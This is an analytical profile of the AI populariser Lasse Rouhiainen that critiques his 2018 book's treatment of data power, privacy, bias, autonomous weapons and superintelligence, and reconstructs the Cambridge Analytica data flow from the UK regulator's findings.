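# Lasse Rouhiainen on AI ethics, risks, privacy and regulation

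## Who Lasse Rouhiainen is and how he writes about AI

Lasse Rouhiainen is a Finnish consultant, public speaker and author based in Alicante, Spain. He writes introductory books about artificial intelligence (AI) for people without technical training. His main work is a book of questions and answers published in 2018, in English as *Artificial Intelligence: 101 Things You Must Know Today About Our Future* and in Spanish as *Inteligencia artificial: 101 cosas que debes saber hoy sobre nuestro futuro*. Most of it is about how AI will affect industries, businesses and jobs. He also touches on the use of personal data, the power of large technology companies and the military use of AI. These topics belong to AI ethics, the study of what harm AI systems may do, who is responsible for it, and what rules should apply to the people who build and use them, and he writes about them as a populariser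 rather than a researcher.

### From video marketing to AI

Rouhiainen worked in marketing before he turned to AI. The short biography on the cover of his *Inteligencia artificial*, published by the Planeta imprint Alienta in Spain, lists AI last among his subjects, after new technologies, video marketing and digital marketing. It credits him with four books and names two, *101 consejos de Facebook Marketing para tu empresa* (101 tips on Facebook marketing for your company) and *Smart Social Media*. The Facebook book is made up of 101 short items, a format he later used for AI. In early 2020 Felipe Flores still introduced him as an expert on both AI and digital marketing, in the podcast episode *#86 How Artificial Intelligence will Change the World with Lasse Rouhiainen*.

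The publisher, Alienta, no longer mentions marketing when it describes Rouhiainen. Its press sheet for his *Inteligencia artificial* (2018) now presents him as a consultant who has trained hundreds of companies in the practical use of AI and has been one of its pioneers since 2018, the year of the book. Research on AI goes back to the 1950s, so "pioneer" can only refer to teaching the subject to business audiences.

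The English edition of the 2018 book appeared on 29 January of that year, and Alienta published the Spanish edition on 20 November. Rouhiainen added news from June 2018 to the Spanish text. He has also written a book on higher education and an article on the same subject, *How AI and Data Could Personalize Higher Education*, on Fierce Network. A guide to ChatGPT followed, also with 101 items. Alienta published his newest book, *Domina la inteligencia artificial antes de que ella te domine a ti* ("Master artificial intelligence before it masters you"), on 28 January 2026. It covers AI in the reader's working and private life.

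### The 2018 book

Rouhiainen wrote the book as 101 numbered questions, each with a short answer in plain language. The English edition has 300 pages and more than 85 diagrams, and is marketed to managers, marketers, entrepreneurs, teachers and students. He deliberately left out technical detail. The cover of the Spanish edition says the book does not explain the technology in detail, and Rouhiainen writes in the first chapter that he wants to arouse curiosity, not to cover everything. Some answers include exercises. For example, after explaining that machines are learning to see, hear and understand language, he asks readers how those abilities could make their own work more efficient.

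The Spanish edition has ten chapters:

| Chapter | Subject | First page | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduction to AI | 15 | 42 |
| 2 | How AI will change many industries | 57 | 36 |
| 3 | How AI will change business processes | 93 | 22 |
| 4 | Chatbots and communication | 115 | 34 |
| 5 | The job market | 149 | 44 |
| 6 | Driverless cars | 193 | 32 |
| 7 | Robots and robotics | 225 | 28 |
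| 8 | What the large technology companies do with AI | 253 | 48 |
| 9 | Frequently asked questions, part one | 301 | 24 |
| 10 | Frequently asked questions, part two | 325 | to the end |

The book's longest chapter covers the activities of the technology companies, and the second longest covers jobs. No chapter is devoted to ethics, law, safety or risk, but ethical questions come up in chapters on other subjects. Jimmy Pons, one of the authors whose endorsements Alienta printed on the cover, praises the book's treatment of the ethical development and use of robots.

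Rouhiainen limits himself to the near future, mainly the next three to ten years, because he considers predictions over thirty or fifty years too difficult. This affects what he can say about danger, as does the way the book is framed. Alienta sells it as a guide to being on the winning side when technology transforms the world. This presents the change as inevitable and adapting to it as the reader's task, so the question of whether anyone should slow or redirect it gets less attention.

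### Basic terms

In his seminars Rouhiainen defines AI as the ability of computers to do things that normally require human intelligence. His longer definition has machines that use algorithms, learn from data and apply what they have learned to decisions, as a person would. An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows step by step. Machine learning, the main approach to AI today, is the part of computing in which, as he puts it, machines learn without anyone programming them for the task. (People still program the learning procedure. What they no longer write by hand are the rules that come out of it.)

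He explains the three usual types of machine learning with a pile of 10,000 photographs, some of which show cats. In supervised learning, people first label example photos as "cat" or "not cat", and the algorithm learns to label new ones. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm gets no labels and sorts the photos by itself. Rouhiainen writes that it would put all the cat photos into one category, which makes the method sound more reliable than it is. The algorithm groups similar pictures, and it may group them by background or lighting instead of by animal. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm improves by trial and reward, which he compares to giving a dog treats when it learns to sit.

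Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which are layers of simple connected calculations that together pick out complicated patterns. It needs a lot of data and computing power. Rouhiainen tells his readers that he will mostly write "artificial intelligence" even where he means machine learning or deep learning. This keeps the text simple, but the distinction matters because some problems arise only in systems that learn. For example, a system can learn bias from its training data. This is the most common source of algorithmic bias, which is systematic unfairness in a system's outputs toward some group.

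His later work also deals with generative AI, which produces new text, images or video. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022. AI agents go further by using software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Personal data is information that relates to an identifiable person, such as messages, grades or location. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, between the two editions of Rouhiainen's book, governs the use of this data. The EU AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, including harm from an AI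 that escapes human control.

### Sources and errors

The opening pages of the Spanish edition, which Planeta offers as an extract, show what kinds of sources Rouhiainen uses. Of their eighteen footnotes, eleven link to news and technology outlets such as *Time*, Quartz, CNBC and the Spanish site Hipertextual, two to Wikipedia entries and two to talks on YouTube. The other three link to a statistics portal, a site for data specialists and a Facebook engineering blog. None links to a scientific paper or a book. The talks are better sources than they may sound, because Rouhiainen uses them to report the views of the speakers themselves, the AI researcher Sebastian Thrun and the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee. His use of Wikipedia is more doubtful. He relies on one entry to explain machine learning, and on the other for an estimate by the bank Merrill Lynch that 80 to 90 percent of business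 data is unstructured (text, images and video, as opposed to numbers and dates in fixed fields).

Rouhiainen's list of games that machines have mastered contains mistakes. He dates the victory of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, over the world champion Garry Kasparov to 1996. Deep Blue won one game that year but lost the match, and it won the rematch in May 1997. He also wants the list to show machines that learn, but Deep Blue is a poor example because it mainly searched through enormous numbers of positions, using chess knowledge that its makers had built in.

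The entry on AlphaGo Zero has a different fault, a source that predates the events it describes. Google's AI company DeepMind presented the program, which taught itself the board game Go, in October 2017, but Rouhiainen cites a *Time* article of 27 January 2016. He cites the same article for DeepMind's victory over the world's best Go player, although the match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol did not begin until March 2016. The events are real and his account is roughly right, but the article cannot support it.

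A mistake about the video game Dota 2 matters more because it concerns how fast AI improves. Rouhiainen writes that OpenAI's system gained in one day the knowledge and skills a person would need 180 years to acquire. OpenAI reported that the system played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day. The figure measures how much practice the program needed, and good human players reach a high level with a tiny fraction of it. Rouhiainen's claims about the speed or dangers of AI are therefore worth checking against his sources.

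### How readers received it

*Artificial Intelligence* (2018) averages about 3.9 out of 5 on Goodreads, a site where members review books. Of its 314 ratings, 110 are five stars, 104 four, 72 three, 21 two and 7 one. The raters are self-selected, and their ratings are better evidence of whether beginners liked the book than of whether it is accurate. Many of the favourable reviewers praise its simple language and links to further reading.

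The critics are more specific. A reviewer called LadyR complained in 2021 that the information is second-hand, citing Wikipedia and YouTube, and that some footnotes are misplaced or wrong, which the extract bears out. Another, Cav, found little for anyone who already knew the subject. Cav also objected that Rouhiainen proposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as an answer to lost jobs without discussing how to fund it or what people would do without work. Manuel Domínguez Álvarez, who reviewed the book in Spanish, also thought it superficial but credited Rouhiainen with honesty for presenting himself from the first lines as a speaker and populariser, and for naming the leading people in the field so that readers can follow them.

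### What he sells, and the ELLIS Alicante claim

Rouhiainen makes money from the adoption of AI by selling talks, workshops and consulting. The Closer, a speaker agency, lists his fee as 5,000 to 10,000 euros in its profile *Lasse Rouhiainen*. A-Speakers writes in its profile *Lasse Rouhiainen* that he has worked with Microsoft, the software company Workday and the drug maker Bayer, and that hotels are a particular strength. Together with Performing Artistes and Thinking Heads, whose profiles are also titled *Lasse Rouhiainen*, these agencies advertise ten different talks. They promise productivity, strategy, competitive advantage or a safer career from nearly all of them. They list ethical and social challenges as a focus of one talk, on the impact of technology on society.

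Because of his commercial position, his claims about the benefits of AI need more checking than his claims about its harms. His warnings also need some checking, since a sense of urgency helps attract people to seminars, but that does not make them false.

Most public information about his career comes from the same agencies and his publisher, and their accounts do not fully agree. Performing Artistes says he has written for *Harvard Business Review*, the BBC and *Business Insider*. The Closer, in a very similar text, says only that these outlets have featured him. A-Speakers shows a perfect customer score based on three reviews.

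In their biographies of Rouhiainen, Alienta and A-Speakers both call him a co-founder of ELLIS Alicante, which would count as a credential in AI ethics. ELLIS Alicante is a non-profit research foundation that works on ethical and human-centred AI, including privacy and the fairness of algorithms. It belongs to ELLIS, a European network of AI research centres. When ELLIS Alicante (2020) announced its creation, it reported that forty founders had each given 1,000 euros and that the Valencian government had promised 1.5 million euros a year. The announcement does not list the founders, and ELLIS Alicante's *Governance* page describes them only as members of Spanish civil society.

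ELLIS Alicante's *Annual Report 2025* gives the title of co-founder to the foundation's scientific director, Nuria Oliver. It does not list Rouhiainen among the trustees, scientific advisers or associated researchers. His absence from the board is not evidence against his being a co-founder, because the foundation keeps founders off it. He may well have been one of the forty donors, which the foundation's own account does not contradict, but it does not name him as one. If he was, "co-founder" refers to a contribution to the founding capital and is not in itself evidence of research on AI ethics.

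## What the 2018 book says about data, company power and the dangers of AI

Rouhiainen begins his discussion of data, in question 3 of the 2018 book, by quoting the slogan "data is the new oil", which he credits to the British mathematician Clive Humby. He considers data better than oil because more people can benefit from it. Only a few companies profited from oil when it was one of the world's most valuable commodities, he argues, but today almost anyone can learn the basics of AI, find free data online and build something valuable with it.

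A few pages later he presents a scheme by the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee that points the other way. Lee describes a data loop of five steps:

1. A company offers a service so useful that people let it use their data.
2. With more data, the company's AI makes better products, for example by personalising what each user sees.
3. Satisfied users recommend the product to friends, which brings more users.
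4. More users almost always mean more income.
5. The company spends the income on better AI experts and scientists, whose research prepares it for the future.

The experts improve the service, the service collects more data, and the cycle repeats. Lee's examples are American companies, but Rouhiainen adds that the steps also apply to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in China.

These two claims are in tension. Free data is enough for a student to train a first model or for a small firm to build a useful tool. But it does not include the kind of data that drives the loop, such as Google's record of what people search for or Facebook's record of whom they know and what they like. So almost anyone can enter the field, but a newcomer has no obvious way to catch up.

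In a made-up example of how a lead can grow, two firms each start at size 100. One runs the loop well and grows by 10 percent a round, while the other grows by 5 percent.

| Rounds | Faster firm | Slower firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 161 | 128 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 259 | 163 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 673 | 265 | 2.5 |

Both firms grow, so Rouhiainen can be right that small firms benefit while Lee is right that the leaders pull ahead. The example assumes constant growth, however, and real companies may slow down. Extra data tends to improve a product less and less, and users can leave. A company may also find a method that needs less data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, needed no human games. (Go has fixed rules, so the program could generate its own practice. A search engine cannot generate its own users.)

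Rouhiainen reports that many experts have demanded that the large technology companies release some of their data so that more companies can use it. He says this raises considerable questions, but in that passage he does not name them or take a position. Privacy must be one of them, since much of this data is personal and people gave it to one company for one purpose.

### Open software as a check on company power

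In chapter 8, Rouhiainen does take a position on the large technology companies. He calls for open-source AI and robotics software, whose code anyone may use and change. He warns that without it, people would depend too much on the large companies' AI, which would give those companies too much power over them. He returns to the idea in question 99, on inequality between countries. Lee had argued in *The New York Times* that poorer countries might have to negotiate with the United States or China for access to AI. As a possible remedy, Rouhiainen suggests more open-source software and free access to research results "and other data". This is the closest he comes to answering the experts' demand, though he does not say whose data he means.

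Open software would probably not be enough. The same chapter describes TensorFlow, a library of machine-learning tools that Google has let anyone use since November 2015. Google gave away the tools but kept the data from its search engine, YouTube and Gmail, so the first step of Lee's loop stayed intact. Openness also carries a risk. In the chapter on robots, Rouhiainen expects most robot code to be open to everyone and sees great potential in this "for good or for bad", but he does not weigh that risk against the danger of concentrated power.

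Rouhiainen criticises Facebook most harshly. After mentioning the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, he writes that Facebook has evidently put profit before the ethical use of data. He is milder about Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies rely on. He predicts that it could quietly become the most powerful technology company, and treats this as a business success. He also quotes its head, Jensen Huang, as saying that the best way to keep AI in good hands is to democratise it, but does not mention that Nvidia sells more chips when more people build AI.

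### The three-to-ten-year horizon

In answer to question 4, on how fast AI is developing, Rouhiainen says that AI learns exponentially while people tend to think linearly, so its achievements will be hard to imagine. He does not say what is growing. In question 3 it was computers' processing power, but a machine's abilities need not grow at the same rate as its computing power.

The book's three-to-ten-year limit comes from the same answer. Rouhiainen published the Spanish edition in November 2018, so the limit falls between 2021 and 2028.

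Limiting a practical guide to the near future makes sense, because readers who are choosing a course, a career or a piece of software need to know about the next few years, and a chapter on 2060 would not help them much. Even forecasts two years ahead can be badly wrong. In the chapter on driverless cars, Rouhiainen repeats an estimate by *Business Insider* that about 10 million such cars would be on the roads by 2020, and a prediction that drones would be the most common delivery method from that year. Neither came true, which is a reason to put little trust in forecasts thirty years ahead.

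Rouhiainen's own claim about exponential growth is an argument against the limit. Something that doubles every year is 8 times as large after three years, about 1,000 times after ten and about a million times after twenty. If AI develops in anything like this way, most of the change comes after the point where he stops. Forecasts can also predict advances too late. Rouhiainen reports a survey in which researchers expected AI to outdo people at writing school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was already writing passable ones in 2022.

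Question 100 includes a warning from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who writes about AI. Tegmark argues that people learned to handle fire by making mistakes, but that even small planning errors with advanced AI could cause great problems, so people need to get it right the first time. Anyone who accepts this has to think about advanced AI well before it arrives, because preparation takes time. The limit therefore makes sense for advice on work and business, but is much harder to defend for a discussion of AI's dangers.

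### Privacy and surveillance

In question 7, Rouhiainen lists eight challenges that AI brings: the job market, loneliness, ethics, political propaganda, inequality between countries, fear, use as a weapon, and hype. Fear and hype concern what people believe about AI more than what it does. Privacy is not on the list, but chapter 9 devotes a question to it.

In the 2018 book, Rouhiainen writes that Google and Facebook in many cases know more about people's daily lives and decisions than the people themselves do. He argues that legislation must change to protect citizens from improper or commercial use of their private information. His emphasis differs from step one of Lee's loop, where users willingly hand over their data in return for a good service. Rouhiainen also reports the view that people should always have access to the data companies hold on them, and points readers to a Google page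 where they can see their own searches and visits.

His main legal example is the GDPR. He picks out three of its provisions:

- People can ask a company to delete their personal data.
- Companies must ask for consent in terms that are easy to understand.
- People can have their data transferred to another provider.

Rouhiainen welcomes the law as an advance for privacy and expects other countries to follow. His summary is accurate enough for beginners, though the right to deletion has exceptions and consent is only one of the legal grounds for using data. He leaves out Article 22, the article closest to his subject, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. He also doesn't mention that letting users take their data to a competitor reduces the leading company's advantage at step one of the data loop.

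Elsewhere in the book, Rouhiainen raises privacy concerns about particular products. He says household robots will probably connect to remote servers and may record private conversations. He expects this worry to slow sales, but he does not propose a rule for what the robots may record. He also says Amazon might use delivery drones to scan homes and personalise its advertising, which he describes as a choice between convenience and privacy.

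Rouhiainen is less critical of surveillance when its purpose is security. He expects Baidu's face recognition, which the company had already tested at hotels, to spread to airports and tourist sites, shorten queues and help solve crimes. He gives one sentence to critics who fear that such a large company would control so much personal information. He also reports, without objection, that Facebook scans posts for signs of terrorism and suicidal intent. When discussing public opinion in the United Kingdom, he mentions people's fear that governments might monitor their private conversations, but he does not say whether he shares it. He proposes no limits on face recognition or state monitoring in the chapters on robots, technology companies and frequent questions.

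### Algorithmic bias

Rouhiainen does not discuss algorithmic bias in chapter 1 or chapters 7 to 10. He mentions a "negative bias" in chapter 9, but he means the human tendency to seek out and remember bad news.

Some passages come close to discussing bias. In question 1, Rouhiainen writes that machines make significantly fewer errors than people doing the same tasks, but he gives no source or exceptions. Even where this is true, a system that makes few errors can still be biased if most of them are about one group. In chapter 9, he mentions that cities could use data from connected devices to predict crime trends. He adds no warning, although such a system may learn from police records, which partly reflect where the police have chosen to patrol.

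In chapter 2 he warns that robo-advisers, programs that give automated investment advice, may favour the funds or shares of companies that have paid for it. This is a real concern about output skewed by a conflict of interest, but he does not connect it with unfair treatment of any group.

### Robot ethics, guidelines and law

In the introduction, Rouhiainen names the ethical use of AI and robots as one of the subjects that most need attention and money, alongside retraining people who lose their jobs and preventing addiction to technology. The chapter on robots mostly raises ethical questions without answering them. He asks how to stop robots from increasing inequality, how to preserve social skills, whether to trust robots fully, what rights they should have, and how to legislate for them. He only hints at his view on rights when he discusses Saudi Arabia's 2017 decision to make the humanoid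 robot Sophia an honorary citizen. He calls a robot an inanimate object and reports that several experts consider such citizenship problematic.

Rouhiainen's most specific proposal is to put an "ethical black box" in every robot so that the robot can explain how it reached its decisions. He did not invent the idea but says he fully agrees with it. Like a flight recorder, the device could help investigators after an accident. It would not prevent the accident, though, and a neural network's explanation of a decision may not match the calculation that produced it.

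The futurist Gerd Leonhard, whose work helped inspire the book, says that technology companies must regulate themselves and accept responsibility, or others will have to do it for them. Rouhiainen completely agrees. He also reprints thirteen principles on ethics and values from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. Under these principles, AI systems should be safe, the cause of any harm should be traceable, people should control their own data, and humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to machines. Rouhiainen wants every AI project to follow the principles and schools and universities to teach them.

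Rouhiainen mistakenly names the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the institute's founder. TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles* lists five founders, including Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but not Bostrom. Rouhiainen correctly says in chapter 1 that Bostrom directs the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and he probably confused the two institutes.

The principles are also general, and Rouhiainen does not explain who should enforce them or what should happen to a company that breaks them. But he writes that nearly every country will have to update its laws, that international legislation and restrictions will be key to how people build and use robots, and that rules against AI-made propaganda will be necessary. He also recommends that governments appoint someone responsible for technology, as the United Arab Emirates did with a minister for AI in October 2017 and Denmark did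 with a technology ambassador earlier that year. Apart from summarizing the GDPR, he does not describe what an AI law should contain, such as mandatory safety tests or rules on who pays for damage.

### Autonomous weapons

Rouhiainen writes that AI can "unfortunately" become a weapon. He argues that armies have adapted many useful tools for war and will probably do the same with AI and robots. His greatest fears about AI include its use by malicious people for war, terrorism or other violence, and the mass production of fake news.

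Rouhiainen relies on two open letters. Elon Musk and more than a hundred company heads and researchers from 26 countries wrote the first to the United Nations in August 2017. Rouhiainen says they asked it to ban AI weapons, but in the passage he quotes, the signatories warn of wars on a larger scale and at a faster pace than people can comprehend, and ask states only to find a way to protect everyone. He credits the second letter, a warning against an arms race in AI, to the AI researcher Toby Walsh, and says 3,105 researchers and 17,701 others signed it.

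Rouhiainen hopes that more of the industry will follow the signatories, tells readers where to sign Walsh's letter, and encourages them to take part in the Future of Life Institute's work. He also endorses the institute's principle that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. This is one of the few places where he asks readers to help stop a use of AI rather than adapt to it. He does not address the main practical objections to a ban, which are that states might cheat because it is hard to verify, and that a country that obeys it may fear falling behind one that does not. He also does not discuss where to draw the line between an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled drone with some automatic functions.

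### Superintelligence

At the end of chapter 1, Rouhiainen explains three levels of AI. Narrow AI does a single task, such as recommending products. General AI, which did not exist when he wrote, would match human intelligence across all fields. The third level is superintelligence, which he defines as Bostrom does. He notes that experts disagree about when general AI will come and that some, including Peter Norvig of Google, think it never will. He writes that debates about such scenarios can cause worry and even panic, and that the book will not spend much time on them.

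In question 82, on people's fears, Rouhiainen says one of the most common is that a superintelligence will harm or kill humans. He attributes this fear to several causes, including Hollywood films, the media's preference for bad news, machines that now see, speak and look human, and public warnings from well-known figures such as Stephen Hawking and Musk. These may well explain why the fear is widespread, but they do not show whether it is justified. For that, he would have to discuss the argument behind the warnings, which is that a very capable system with badly chosen goals could do great damage without anyone intending it. One of the principles he reprints addresses this problem by requiring that the goals of highly autonomous systems match human values, but he does not explain why such a rule might be necessary.

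Rouhiainen reassures readers that hundreds of experts, and organisations such as the Future of Life Institute, are already dealing with the problem, and he firmly believes they are doing good preventive work. He therefore advises readers to stop worrying about exaggerated headlines and think about how to use AI, how to use it ethically and how to retrain the people it will put out of work. This is sensible advice for people whose fear of AI comes from films. But the experts' efforts don't guarantee success, and they may be working hard on the problem because it is serious.

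In question 90, Rouhiainen reports a Future of Humanity Institute survey of 352 AI researchers. They estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at every task within 45 years, and expected it to do so at writing bestsellers by 2049 and at surgery by 2053. He admits that readers may find this shocking and start to imagine AI taking control of the world, but he says he is convinced that AI will mainly do repetitive tasks and leave people more time for creative work. The survey does not support him on this, because an AI that outperforms people at every task also outperforms them at creative ones. He adds that most of the researchers expected AI's effect on humanity to be positive.

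His selection from the institute's principles also omits the ones that deal most directly with the subject. The full list has 23 principles in three groups, and the last five concern longer-term issues. Those five include avoiding strong assumptions about how capable AI can become and planning in proportion to the risks, especially catastrophic ones. Rouhiainen mentions this group but reprints only the principles on ethics and values.

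In 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Nothing in the 2018 book goes nearly so far, and Rouhiainen had offered the institute's preventive work as a reason not to worry.

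## Personal data, bias and misuse in his articles and talks, 2019 to 2022

After the 2018 book, Rouhiainen discussed personal data in universities and political campaigns, in his 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article *How AI and Data Could Personalize Higher Education* and his 2022 essay *Unethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. His February 2020 podcast interview with Felipe Flores also touched on biased algorithms.

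### Student data

In the *Harvard Business Review* article, Rouhiainen promotes using AI and data to tailor university teaching to each student. Such a system typically records which exercises a student gets wrong, how long each one takes and when the student logs in. It compares this record with those of earlier students to predict where the student will struggle, then suggests an exercise or alerts a teacher.

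The predictions usually improve with more detailed records, but those records also reveal more about the student. Universities have always kept grades, but login times and missed classes are more sensitive because a change in them may point to an illness, a night job or a family crisis that the student never mentioned.

In the European Union, the GDPR makes the university responsible for such data because the university decides what to collect and why, and national data protection authorities enforce the rules. Students' consent may not be enough, because it counts only if they can freely refuse, and they may not feel free to refuse the institution that awards their degree. More is at stake when software helps decide admissions or grades, which the EU AI Act classes as high-risk uses.

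The Spanish company 1MillionBot, which lists Rouhiainen as a board member on its team page, built Lola, a chatbot that helps applicants to the University of Murcia with pre-registration and enrolment. According to the company's *Leadership in management Generative, cognitive AI and advanced AI Agents*, Lola answered more than 38,708 questions in its first year with a success rate above 91 percent. The company also says that *Harvard Business Review* covered the project, most likely referring to Rouhiainen's article. The team page is undated, so he may have joined the board after 2019. If he was already a member when he wrote about universities and AI, his readers needed to know.

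The figures come from the seller, which does not explain how it measured success. If they are accurate, a failure rate of just under 9 percent would mean that Lola got wrong or could not answer up to about 3,480 questions. A failure matters much more when the question is about an enrolment deadline than when it is about the library's opening hours.

Lola is also an example of how a helpful service can become a source of data. 1MillionBot advertises that its assistants generate data for its clients, who can use a dashboard to find patterns and learn about their users. The company lists student retention among its services for universities and says it now works with thirty of them. It also offers legal help with confidentiality and AI rules. An applicant who asks a chatbot about grants or disability support may not realize that the question could be used to analyze who is likely to leave.

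### Bias and the 2020 podcast

Flores asked Rouhiainen about ethical concerns, what people fail to understand about decision-making algorithms, where bias comes from, and how human-centred AI differs from consumer-centred AI. The published episode notes list these questions with their starting times, but not his answers. The four questions take up about seven and a half minutes of the 56-minute conversation. Flores later asked about future challenges in the data field.

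Rouhiainen claimed in 2018 that machines make fewer errors than people. That leaves open whether machines are biased, as a made-up example from higher education shows.

Suppose a university has 1,000 students, of whom 100 will drop out. Its software correctly flags 80 of those 100, but it also flags 90 of the 900 who would have stayed. The software is right about 890 students, so the university can truthfully call it 89 percent accurate, even though more than half of the 170 students it flags would have stayed.

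Suppose that 300 of the 900 who stay have part-time jobs, and that 60 of the 90 false alarms fall on them. The software then wrongly flags 20 percent of the students with jobs and only 5 percent of the others, though its overall accuracy is still 89 percent. The cause may be the training data, if working students dropped out more often in the past because the timetable clashed with their shifts. In that case the software would be treating the effects of a bad timetable as a trait of the student. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to an offer of tutoring, but a lot if the student loses a scholarship.

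The last of the four questions, on human-centred and consumer-centred AI, is about whose interests count. A consumer-centred product succeeds if it satisfies its user, while human-centred AI, in the usual sense of the term, should also respect the rights of everyone else it affects. The notes to another, undated interview on Podbean describe Rouhiainen as a supporter of "the Human Centered AI initiative" but do not name the organisation behind it. The topics listed for that interview include AI's effect on how people think about privacy.

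The notes by Flores also link to MyData, a movement with Finnish roots that aims to give people control over the data about them. In its model, a person can see which organisations hold their data, give or withdraw permission for each use, and move the data from one service to another. For instance, a student could take a learning record from one university to another and withhold it from an employer.

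Individual control works best for data that concerns one person. A list of friends or a group photo concerns everyone in it, and one person may agree to share it when another would refuse. Most of the people in Rouhiainen's best-known example lost control of their data this way.

### How one quiz reached 87 million people

Rouhiainen's lead example in *Unethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* is that Facebook gave Cambridge Analytica access to the data of 87 million users. Cambridge Analytica was the name under which the British SCL group did most of its business. Its political work relied on micro-targeting, which uses data about people to select small groups and show them different messages.

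The most detailed official account is ICO (2020), a letter to Parliament from Elizabeth Denham, then head of the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Her staff had examined 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. The data moved in five steps:

1. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, made a Facebook app called *thisisyourdigitallife*, which included a personality quiz. Some 300,000 people used it and allowed it to read their Facebook data.
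2. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app read data about each user's friends, unless a friend had blocked this in their own privacy settings.
3. Kogan combined the quiz results with records of what people had "liked" on Facebook. This let him estimate the personalities of the friends too, although they had not taken the quiz.
4. In June 2014 Kogan's company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell the data, or estimates made from it, to SCL.
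5. The two companies matched these records to SCL's existing files on American voters by name, date of birth and location.

The number of people exposed per user is calculated from the ICO's figures, most of which came from Facebook. Facebook gave two different counts of the app's British users.

| | Users of the app | People whose data it collected | People per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 300,000 | up to 87 million | up to 290 |
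| UK, lower count of users | 1,040 | at least 1 million | at least 960 |
| UK, higher count of users | 1,765 | at least 1 million | at least 570 |

The worldwide figure means that each user exposed up to 289 other people on average. This differs from the length of a typical friend list because someone who was friends with several users counts only once. The British ratio is higher partly because the app could also reach people in the UK through friends abroad, so British users did not expose all of the million themselves.

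Rouhiainen's summary needs two corrections. Facebook gave 87 million as its upper estimate of how many people the app collected data about. According to the ICO, the data that reached SCL eventually covered about 30 million registered American voters.

"Gave" is also too simple, because Facebook gave access to Kogan's app and Kogan sold the results to Cambridge Analytica. The timeline still reflects badly on Facebook. In April 2014 it restricted what apps could learn about users and their friends, but it let existing apps keep the old access until May 2015. On 6 May 2014 Kogan asked to keep his extended access after May 2015 for research. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms of service, but it did not block the app. About four weeks later Kogan signed the contract with SCL, and he went on collecting data for commercial use.

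### What Cambridge Analytica did with the data

SCL boasted in its marketing of having more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. Denham thought this might be an exaggeration. Among the files that her staff found evidence of, as they stood in September 2015, were these:

| Type of data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
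| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality profiles | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five, and each would have had about 4,130 data points. The ICO did not have a complete list of the company's data, so this does not disprove the 5,000 figure, but it makes the figure look doubtful for most adults.

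The table also shows that most of the data points came not from Facebook but from voter files and commercial data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about consumers. Stricter rules for Facebook apps would not have affected that trade. For anyone worried about surveillance, the ordinary market in personal data is at least as important as the scandal.

SCL's methods were ordinary too. Its analysts downloaded free, widely used machine-learning software, tried different models and kept the ones that predicted best. The ICO found no sign of proprietary technology in this work. The models scored voters on things like party preference, using likes for pages about the Bible, the National Rifle Association or Barack Obama. SCL could then group similar voters and aim advertising at them.

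Denham doubted that the scores were accurate. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but probably did much worse with anyone else. That is a serious weakness, because the app's 300,000 users would have made up only 1 percent of the 30 million even if all of them had been American voters. The personality profiles of the rest were guesses based on other people's answers. Some of SCL's staff were sceptical about the results and worried about what their bosses were claiming in public.

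Nobody can tell from this evidence whether the Facebook data changed any votes. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of it, possibly in the 2016 presidential election, but could not establish whether any particular campaign had used particular data from Kogan. Even if it had, a researcher would still have to compare voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not to find out whether the advertisements changed votes. An accurate prediction that someone is anxious or conservative does not show that an advertisement can change how that person votes.

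The evidence on the UK's 2016 EU referendum is clearer. The data Kogan supplied to SCL was about American voters, and Denham concluded that nobody could have used it in the referendum. Some newspapers took this to mean that Cambridge Analytica had no connection to the campaigns to leave. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that Denham had written a letter of limited scope, not an official report, and that informed critics had never made the allegation it was supposed to refute. The objection to the headlines is fair, because Denham herself wrote that Cambridge Analytica seemed to have done a little work for Leave.EU, one of the campaigns, analysing UK Independence Party membership data.

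Denham's evidence also had gaps, because several senior figures refused to be interviewed and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. UK Parliament's transcript of a later hearing shows the MP Kevin Brennan asking her about further evidence from Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica executive, which had come out after the letter. None of this changes the account of how the app worked, but it is a reason not to treat the letter as the definitive account of everything the company did.

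The case is an odd lead example for an essay on the unethical use of AI, because the clearest wrong happened before any AI was involved. Kogan's app took data from its users' friends, who had never agreed to it, and that would have been just as wrong if SCL had sorted the voters by hand. Machine learning made the misuse worse by making it practical to score 30 million people. But a rule that dealt only with algorithms would have applied only after the friends' data had been taken.

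### Who had to answer for it

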